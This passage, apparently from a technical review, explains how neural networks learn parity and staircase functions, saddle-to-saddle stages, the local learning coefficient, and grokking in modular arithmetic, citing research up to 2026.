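| x1x2x3 | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | n⁵ | 10,000,000,000 |

Adding one intermediate product to the six-bit parity cuts the predicted time by a factor of a million. As the second row shows, a staircase can skip a step with little increase in predicted time, because the exponent starts to grow only when three new bits have to be learned together.

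One of their experiments used 100 input bits and a target with four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The test error fell in separate drops, and it plateaued between them while the network stayed near a saddle. The last product added five new bits and took roughly n⁴ steps to learn. A 14-bit parity by itself would have a leap of 14, and learning it would take more steps than any computer could run.

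The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for normally distributed inputs and two-layer networks, using a modified procedure that trains the layers separately. Their proof also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows, and it excludes some rare choices of coefficients. The 2026 paper on network depth extends the idea to hierarchical staircases, in which a new term can combine several earlier ones.

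### The same parity under different training

The plain three-bit parity can become easy without any change to the rule. One way is to make the inputs uneven. Suppose that each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, so that its average is ½. The covariance between the label and a relevant bit is then (½)²·(1 − ¼) = 0.19, while for an irrelevant bit it is still zero. To see why, write each bit as its average plus a deviation, xi = ½ + zi, and multiply out:

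x1x2x3 = ⅛ + ¼(z1 + z2 + z3) + ½(z1z2 + z1z3 + z2z3) + z1z2z3.

As *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains, the bias has turned a single product into a staircase.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) found that biased data alone are not enough. The networks fitted the biased examples but made errors on balanced strings, which they had hardly ever seen. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore used a curriculum, an ordering of the training examples, that began with biased strings to reveal the relevant bits and then switched to balanced ones. They proved that this curriculum learns any parity of k bits, for even k, with an amount of computation that is a power of n whose exponent does not grow with k. They also ran it on a parity of 20 bits out of 100, for which there are about 5 × 10^20 candidates.

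Somebody has to supply the biased examples, which is a limitation if the data set is fixed. But Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that it is sometimes enough to show the sparse inputs in a fixed mixture before the dense ones. A curriculum can also fail because its early stages teach the wrong bits. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed rules that use one set of bits when the string contains few +1s and another set when it contains many. For any fixed number of stages, the curriculum fails on some rule of this type.

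A half-trained network can also provide first steps. In progressive distillation, a small student network learns from successive checkpoints of a larger teacher. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the parity of six bits out of 100, using a teacher with 50,000 hidden units and students with 100. The teacher's accuracy rose abruptly between about 9.7 and 10.8 million training steps. Each student learned from one checkpoint from the beginning, middle or end of that rise, and then from the finished teacher. Only the students that received the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

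The finished teacher gives correct labels, which are no more informative than the original data. The half-trained teacher makes mistakes, and its answers correlate with the individual relevant bits, a correlation that disappears as the teacher improves. So even when its accuracy rises abruptly, the teacher passes through an intermediate state that another network can learn from.

Supervising the intermediate steps helps most. An eight-bit parity splits into seven two-bit products arranged in a tree, with four at the bottom, then two, then one. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn such a parity in a single gradient update when the training data include the correct value of every product. They also proved that without those values, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough when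 the number of bits in the parity is proportional to the input length, although this proof lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradients.

Later experiments found similarly large differences. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning on a parity task took about a million examples without a curriculum and at most about 200 with one, whether the curriculum lengthened the problems or gradually withdrew hints. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) also uses partial solutions as hints. Showing the model one of three relevant bits leaves only a two-bit parity to find. Ordering the data isn't always enough, though. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) introduced 20 input bits one at a time. Models with no room for intermediate computation got steadily worse as the parity grew, while models that could use more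 and more intermediate tokens stayed almost perfect.

Ordinary text contains worked solutions to some problems and only the answers to others. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this mixture in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* by training a transformer to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples wrote out the running product bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The transformer's accuracy stayed at 50% throughout pretraining on about ten million examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then quickly raised it to 100%, provided pretraining had gone on long enough.

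The score stayed flat partly because the model was tested by always choosing its most likely next token. After the first token, stopping had a probability of about 0.6 and continuing about 0.4, so the model always stopped and in effect guessed. When it instead chose tokens at random according to its own probabilities, it wrote out the full working a quarter of the time and got those answers right. It guessed the rest, for an accuracy of 25% + ½ × 75% = 62.5%. The model had already learned the procedure during pretraining, and reinforcement learning mostly made it use the procedure every time.

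### Which rules can evolve

Selection faces the same obstacle as gradient descent, for reasons Valiant (2009) explains mathematically in *Evolvability*. He models an organism as a function that responds to n conditions, each either present or absent. Its performance is its average score across situations, with +1 for an ideal response and −1 for any other. Each generation can try only a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences, and selection depends only on the mutants' total scores. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process gets close to the ideal in a number of generations that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

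Valiant proved that simple "and" rules are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. Suppose the ideal response is to act when conditions 1 and 4 are both present. An organism that checks only condition 1 responds correctly three-quarters of the time and has a performance of 0.5, which gives it an advantage over one that responds at random. With a parity, every wrong set of conditions has a performance of exactly 0. Evolving a parity would therefore require an exponentially large population or an exponential number of generations.

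The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman later connected this model more closely to statistical queries. A correlational query is a restricted type that measures only how well some function of the input agrees with the label. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when it can be learned from correlational queries. The equivalence holds because a learner can use these queries to compare mutants, and someone can design mutations so that the survivors record the answers. Abbe and colleagues use the same kind of query for their lower bounds on leaps, so the theory of which short rules can evolve shares much of its mathematics with the theory of which ones networks learn quickly.

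The model covers one stage of evolution with a fixed target. Valiant suggests that real organisms go through a series of stages, each with a target that earlier stages and the environment have made reachable. The self-copying programs of Lenski and colleagues are a small example. Their hardest function, EQU, is a two-bit parity with the sign reversed, applied to each pair of bits. It evolved only when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions. The comparison is loose, because the task specified which bits to compare and the programs had to evolve a way to build the operation.

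### Is general reasoning a parity or a staircase?

The parity takes fewer bits to describe than the staircase but far more training to learn, and the same parity becomes easy to learn when the inputs are unevenly distributed or the data include intermediate steps. So the length of the general core, if there is one, doesn't determine whether a learner can acquire it in steps.

There are good reasons to expect written language to be closer to a staircase function than to sparse parity. It contains problems of every difficulty, and many texts show at least some of the working. Its patterns are also far from uniformly random, so many parts of a rule are likely to correlate with the right answer on their own. A person who can reliably combine two facts predicts more than one who can't, even if neither can combine ten. *The subset parity learning problem* suggests that language models probably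 learn to solve complex problems using such "training wheels", and that the resulting methods may be less efficient than the best possible ones.

The number of training steps required also suggests that gradient descent can reach a core only if its leaps are small or the data makes large leaps much easier to learn. Suppose that a network has to pick the parts of the core from 10,000 candidate features. If the leap formula carried over, a leap of 6 would take about 10^20 steps, which is far too many for any training run. A leap of 3 would take about 10^8 steps with one example each. That is small compared with the trillions of tokens in a large pretraining run, but enough for a real plateau and an abrupt fall in the loss.

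Reasoning resembles parity in some ways. One wrong step can ruin a long calculation, and flipping one condition can reverse the answer. Published proofs leave out most of the failed attempts and private thoughts that produced them, so the most useful intermediate steps may be missing from the data. Right-or-wrong scores in reinforcement learning don't reward those steps separately. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent natural tasks contain subtasks like parity.

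The evidence favours a staircase with some steps missing, where abilities grow gradually for a while and stall wherever the next useful piece needs several new parts at once, as in the experiment with products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. General reasoning would arrive suddenly only if a large gap came just before the piece that makes reasoning general. Estimating the length of that stall with the leap formula would require knowing how many parts were still missing, and nobody has a way to count them for general reasoning.

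## Learning in stages: saddle-to-saddle dynamics and developmental measurements

In a staircase function, learning one piece makes the next one learnable. Networks can also learn in stages when the pieces are unrelated. If the weights start small, training often passes close to a series of saddle points and adds a feature each time it leaves one, so the loss alternates between plateaus and sharp drops. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. If the general core were one such feature, the network could learn it quickly but late in training.

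### Two modes of different strength

The clearest case is a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. The layers multiply into a single matrix, so the network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, yet it still learns in stages. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the equations for its training by splitting the relation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together.

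Suppose a network predicts ten properties of animals, each coded as +1 or −1, from two facts: whether the animal is a bird or a fish, and whether it is large or small. All four combinations are equally common. The first fact determines nine properties and the second determines the tenth. The data contain two modes, with strengths √9 = 3 and √1 = 1.

In a network with two layers, the learned amount w of each mode changes at the rate

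dw/dt = 2w(s − w),

which for s = 1 is the earlier product of two parts. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w0 − 1)e^(−2st)).

If both modes start at w0 = 0.000001, the times are as follows.

| Share of the mode learned | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 8.0 |

The loss, half the total squared error, starts at 5 and falls by less than 1% in the first 1.5 units of time. By time 3.2 it has dropped to 0.5. Over the next 1.8 units it falls by about 4%, because the network is near a saddle where it has learned the strong mode but almost none of the weak one. Then it learns the weak mode and the loss goes to zero.

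Both modes grow from the start, but the weak mode doubles every 0.35 units and the strong mode every 0.12. When the strong mode reaches 90%, the weak mode has grown 300-fold but is still only 0.03% complete. They look like separate stages only because their growth rates differ.

Adding layers widens the gap between when the strong and weak modes are learned. With L layers, the equation becomes dw/dt = L·w^(2−2/L)·(s − w). From the same starting point, a four-layer network takes about 167 time units to learn the strong mode and 500 to learn the weak one, although each mode takes no more than two units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value.

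These formulas assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that are aligned with the modes and equally large in every layer. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the general pattern holds even when the starting weights are not aligned or balanced. When they trained a six-layer network with five modes on random batches, it still learned the modes in order of strength but took longer to learn each one. The random error in the gradient along a mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode, then fell to zero if the labels had no noise. In principle, this error could serve as a progress measure.

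### Why other architectures show the same pattern

Many networks learn simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain this bias with a theory in which a function is simple if the architecture can compute it with few units, which may be neurons, image filters or attention heads.

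Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its gradient is zero. If we add a second unit whose weights are all zero, the output doesn't change and the gradient is still zero. This point is usually a saddle for the larger network, which could reach a lower loss. A unit with zero weights also stays at zero during training, and two units with identical weights get identical updates, so they stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time.

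Stages also require a mechanism that makes the network take on new units a few at a time, and Zhang and colleagues found two. In linear networks, the data cause this, because every unit aligns with the strongest remaining mode. In a simplified form of attention, the starting weights cause it, because a unit's strength v grows roughly like dv/dt = v², so whichever unit is ahead pulls further ahead. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.038, so its lead has grown from 25% to 26-fold.

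The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding heads to simplified attention shortened its plateaus, because the leading heads then started closer together, but widening linear networks had little effect. When all modes were equally strong, linear networks learned them together after the first plateau, whereas simplified attention kept its later plateaus. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both. However, networks built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, even with small starting weights.

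A function that a network can compute with few units may still have a long description, and networks learn the staircase function before parity, even though parity has a shorter description. A simplicity bias toward few units is therefore no reason to expect a compact core early in training.

A network may also never reach a later stage. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features did not affect the networks' classifications, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. If narrow rules of thumb already predict the training data, training puts little pressure on the network to learn a general method.

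### What theorists have proved for deep networks

Theorists have proved the whole sequence of stages for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data. For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt call it an open problem to show that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout. In their experiments, however, a network left one saddle and then approached another, with many of its unused neurons still near zero.

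Most proofs about deep nonlinear networks cover only the departure from the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed the best direction for leaving the all-zero state. In layer ℓ of that direction, the largest component is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as large. This suggests that deep layers start with something simple. Bantzis and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the rest of training follows the same pattern.

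Rawal and DeWeese proved that a network does not always learn features one at a time. In the deep networks they studied, which have a single output, the target can contain several nonlinear features that all begin to grow together when training leaves the first saddle, in proportions fixed in advance by the data and the target.

Zhang and colleagues' results about zero gradients and idle units hold for deep networks of many kinds, but their analysis of training dynamics covers only two-layer networks. They conjecture that in deeper networks, the way a unit's output depends on its own weights still predicts which of the two mechanisms operates. Transformers also have skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. A transformer might grow by bringing whole layers into use, but the theory does not yet predict which layers would change at each stage.

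### A different optimiser can reverse the order

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Muon, a recent optimiser, has spread quickly because it trains networks fast, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. The gradient for a weight matrix can be split into directions of different sizes. Muon keeps the directions but makes their sizes roughly equal, so a weak mode gets about as large an update as a strong one.

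*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, March 2026) compared gradient descent with a simplified Muon that makes the sizes exactly equal and leaves out momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into each step. In linear networks trained without the noise of random batches, gradient descent learned the modes one by one, whereas simplified Muon learned them all at the same speed and avoided the saddles. The weak modes finished first because they had less far to go. In the paper's analysis of simplified attention, heads similarly formed one at a time under gradient descent and together under simplified Muon.

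The difference affected what the networks learned as well as when. In one experiment, seven input sources each represented the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven output channels had to output the same simple function of those numbers, all through one shared hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. A compact solution was available to both optimizers. Ordinary gradient descent with random batches found it, learning a common representation that also gave correct answers for the untrained pairings. Simplified Muon, also with random batches, did not find it, and fitted the 14 pairings perfectly but did poorly on the others.

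Learning features together can also help. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had an added pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape than Muon did and performed better once the pixel was removed. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent relied on it instead, and Muon did better.

Practical training uses random batches, and Jacobs and Burkholz showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* (October 2026) that the noise from these batches can restore sequential learning. For a single mode, full-batch Muon in effect uses only the sign of the slope. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to a slope of 0.1, the sign is correct 54% of the time, so the average step is 0.08. With a slope of 0.3, the sign is correct 62% of the time and the average step is 0.24. The average steps are again nearly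 proportional to the slopes, so strong modes regain their advantage.

Their equations for two-layer networks apply to the two modes in the animal example. The rows below use different units of time, so only values within the same row can be compared.

| Training rule | Strong mode reaches 90% | Weak mode reaches 90% | Weak mode when the strong one reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.9 | 8.0 | 0.03% |
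| Muon, full batch | 3.3 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Muon, very noisy batches | 2.1 | 3.6 | 61% |

Noise restores the order in which modes are learned, but not the long wait between them. In the theory, adding layers sharpens the separation. Jacobs and Burkholz also saw clear delays when they trained small linear networks, and suggest that their formula understates the effect because it treats the noise as equally large in every direction. In vision and language models, smaller batches led to representations with fewer effective dimensions. This is only indirect evidence of a restored simplicity bias, because a finished model can be simple without having learned its features in sequence.

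The data and the target are the same in every row of the table, so the stages depend on the starting weights, the architecture, the optimiser and the batch size as well as on the target algorithm.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers have no list of modes to track in a real language model, so they look for stages by measuring the network as a whole. One measurement comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings produce the same outputs. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's measure of complexity to the neighbourhood of a particular set of weights.

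Take a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor that is sometimes present. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. With two weights and the loss w1² + w2², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the area. With the loss w1²·w2⁴, λ is ¼, and halving ε still leaves 84% of the area. Informally, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved. A low value means that many small changes to the weights barely matter. The LLC is thus a kind of description length, but for one trained network on its own data rather than for an abstract algorithm.

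No one can compute this volume directly for a large network, so researchers sample it. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes gradient steps with added random noise, while an extra term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of examples and Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n. With a million examples, an average increase of 0.001 in the loss gives an LLC of about 72. The method gave accurate values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true values are known. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower LLCs, which is further evidence that the optimiser influences how complex a solution training finds.

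A rising LLC suggests that the network depends on more precisely set weights, as it might when new structure forms. A falling LLC suggests that the network has become simpler or more redundant. The expectation that such changes come in stages is borrowed from the theory of an ideal Bayesian learner, which judges every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. To a first approximation, this learner favours the region with the lowest nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss.

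Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. The second becomes preferable after about 43,000 examples, and its share of the learner's belief rises from 5% to 95% within roughly 650 examples. Its small advantage in accuracy accumulates with more data until it outweighs the penalty for its greater complexity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) reason similarly about description length in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They predict that learners abandon a simple shortcut for a complex feature once there is enough data to justify the longer description.

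### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through training in two models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, and the other was a model with about 50,000 weights trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the LLC curve was briefly flat, then looked for changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure.

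| Model | Stage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | LM1 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | LM2 | Begins to use position and learns common phrases |
| Language | LM3 | Heads that look at the previous token begin to form |
| Language | LM4 | Completes a circuit for copying from earlier text |
| Regression | LR1 | Gives the best answer that ignores the examples |
| Regression | LR2 | Infers the rule from the examples |
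| Regression | LR3 and LR4 | Specialises in the kinds of problem used in training |

The language model had a fifth stage with no such clear counterpart. Training runs from other random starting points divided into similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show clear boundaries between stages, so the LLC measured something they did not.

It is unclear how much these stages show, because the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by pulling the sampler strongly back towards the checkpoint, but they had to choose how strongly. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the sampled region must be large enough to capture the valley around the checkpoint without taking in neighbouring ones. *Almost Bayesian*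 (2025) also notes that one has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and that enlarging it can lower the true coefficient but never raise it.

The connection between gradient descent and the Bayesian learner is also unproven. Corlouer and colleagues point out that the noise in gradient descent varies with direction and position, so training can get stuck in places that a Bayesian learner would leave. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection is not yet understood, and they use the theory to motivate looking at flat points, not to derive them.

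A stage in this sense can also be long. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve and measured its slope against the logarithm of training time, on which steps 1,000 to 10,000 take up as much room as steps 10,000 to 100,000. So a late stage can last for most of the run. They expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual. Because the LLC is a single number for the whole network, it can give evidence that something changed without identifying the mechanism.

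### One late stage, or many too small to notice?

In the linear model, distinct stages can merge into a smooth curve. Suppose a two-layer network learns a long series of modes with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, all starting at 0.000001. The first mode rises from 10% to 90% in 2.2 units, and the second reaches its halfway point about 6 units after the first, so their steps are visible. The fiftieth mode takes 110 units to rise, and about 25 modes pass their halfway points during that time. It also accounts for less than 0.03% of the initial loss. Although it follows an S-shaped curve like the others, its step isn't visible in the total loss.

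There is evidence of the same effect in trained networks. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that particular skills can improve abruptly while the overall loss changes smoothly. These abrupt gains became visible when the loss was calculated separately for different types of example. A general core could therefore form quickly but hardly affect the average loss, if few training examples depended on it.

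The core would arrive in one late stage only if nearly everything else was already in place and it still depended on a single weak feature, or on several parts that grow together. A weak feature alone would make the core late but not very abrupt. In the two-layer model, the rise of the strength-1 mode takes about a third as long as the wait before it, compared with less than 1% in the four-layer model. A late and abrupt core is therefore most plausible if its remaining parts must strengthen together across several layers.

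A compact general core seems more likely to form in many smaller stages than all at once. Even the copying circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-weight model, which is far simpler than general reasoning, formed over two stages, after an earlier stage in which the model learned to use position. A core with more components would have more opportunities to form piece by piece, especially if some of them also helped with other tasks. This extrapolates from very small models, and the last piece to form could still make a large difference to behaviour.

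## Grokking: how a compact algorithm overtakes memorisation

A network that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples can also lower its loss by memorising the answers. Memorising is often quicker than learning a general method, so the network may still be learning the general method when its training loss is already close to zero. Its performance on unseen examples then improves long after it appeared to have finished learning. Researchers call this grokking, and of all the experimental results in this debate, it looks most like a compact core being learned all at once.

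### Late generalisation in arithmetic tables

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights to complete tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 much as hours do after 12. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network's inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible questions and tested it on the other half.

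The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test questions stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps, while its test loss rose. It needed almost a million steps to get nearly all the test questions right.

The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough. In a table of ways to rearrange five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised the training set but did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table. That formula is hardly longer than the others, so a short rule doesn't guarantee grokking.

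### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% (about 3,830) of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network had turned addition into rotation. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113, and place each number n on a circle at the angle wn. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

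cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It scores every possible answer c with a third:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The wrapping needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number moves its point through k full turns.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but with k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990. The network added the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

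Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. The network's weights and internal activity repeated regularly as the input numbers changed. The final map from neurons to answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely matched simple formulas in the sines and cosines of one frequency. In the strongest test, the researchers removed parts of the computation. Removing the ten patterns made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while keeping only those patterns halved its loss. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method with other frequencies.

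### The circuit forms before the test score moves

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies and a constant are kept in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network could still answer those pairs from memory. Training had three phases.

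| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Circuit formation took 8,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Training and test loss both stayed flat during this phase, although the network increasingly relied on the trigonometric circuit for pairs it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, as weight decay removed the memorised answers, even though the weights changed mostly gradually.

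A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the general circuit adds a score g to the correct answer, and the memorising circuit adds a score m to the correct answer for training pairs but to some wrong answer for unseen pairs. Over 8,000 epochs, g rises steadily from 0 to 20 while m falls steadily from 20 to 0. For training pairs, the correct answer's total score is always 20, so the training loss doesn't change. For unseen pairs, if only those two answers compete, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^(m−g)). This probability rises from 10% to 90% in about 880 epochs, around when g overtakes m.

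The researchers could compute these measures only after they understood the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes this as the usual procedure. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. All five of their networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began at different times.

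### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

After a network has fitted its training set, it can still lower its loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. This normally takes larger weights, which increases the weight-decay penalty. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. When two circuits both answer the training questions, training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

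Efficiency is connected to description length here, though the two are different. A memorising circuit must store each new training pair, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a general circuit already covers the new pairs. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise. For a given score, the weights of these networks grew with the size of the training set, while the weights of networks that used only the trigonometric circuit did not.

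There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network could lose a general rule it had already learned, which they called ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the whole table perfectly and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although every remaining example agreed with the general rule. As predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay.

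Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, and many others paused there. One run stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%.

However, the critical size for a task depends on whether the network has already learned the rule. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that already had the rule fell to that level only when they had 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore call the idea of a single critical size oversimplified.

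Efficiency explains which circuit eventually dominates, but the delay occurs because the general circuit forms more slowly. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues made each circuit's strength the product of two numbers. The simulation grokked when one of these numbers started at 0.005 for the general circuit and at 1 for the memorising circuit. When both circuits started equally strong, the delay disappeared. They leave open why general circuits form slowly in real networks. A plausible reason is that several weak parts have to grow together, since the trigonometric method needs its layers to work in combination.

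### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their division example. Varma and colleagues accept this, and suggest that gradient descent also has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue instead, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, that a grokking network first fits its training set through lazy training and learns useful features later, through rich training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain these terms in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. In lazy training, the weights barely move and the network fits the data with the features it had at random initialisation. In rich training, it learns new features suited to the task.

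They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the training set, so the features barely change. When α is small, the weights have to move further and the features change early. As they lowered α, the delay shortened steadily until it vanished, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues also found grokking in a small network trained without weight decay to add numbers modulo 23, while the overall size of its weights increased.

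Their account also explains why the amount of data matters. In one of their tasks, the target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, but a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. With 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, the lazy network needs a million examples and the feature-learning network needs a thousand. Grokking can occur between those amounts, where a network can generalise only after its features change.

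In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to rounding. Once all the training answers are correct, scaling up every score by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer. In many networks, enlarging the weights does this, and the gradient comes to point mostly in that direction. Eventually the scores are so far apart that the computer rounds the loss to zero. With two possible answers and 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct answer's score leads by 17, because e^−17 is about 0.00000004 and adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The correct answers then contribute no gradient, and learning stops.

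Prieto and colleagues tested the two parts of this explanation separately. They prevented the rounding failure by replacing the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay, again while their weights grew. To prevent the useless scaling, they removed the part of the gradient g that points along the weights w, leaving g − (w·g / w·w)w. Networks trained this way generalised without a long delay. Weight decay also counteracts this scaling, which would explain why it so reliably produces grokking.

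Some networks grok while their weights grow, so the weights don't have to shrink first. Rounding isn't necessary for a delay either, since Kumar and colleagues also found grokking with squared error, where enlarging correct scores indefinitely would raise the loss. However, ungrokking fits the efficiency account best, because a move from lazy to rich training gives no obvious reason for a network to lose good features when some of its data are removed.

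These accounts mostly explain different things. Efficiency helps to determine which solution lasts, the speed of feature learning affects how long the better solution takes to form, and rounding can stop training before that solution forms. In March 2026, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* still called the length of the delay an unresolved question. Tiny numerical differences can also determine whether grokking happens. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), small networks were trained on addition modulo 10 with identical data and starting weights, but on either one or four processor threads, which changes only the order of some additions. Changing the number of threads raised the best accuracy from 25% to 100% in one pair of runs and lowered it from 80% to zero in another.

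### What happens when the delay disappears

In modular arithmetic, researchers have changed the delay without making the rule any shorter or longer.

| Change | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
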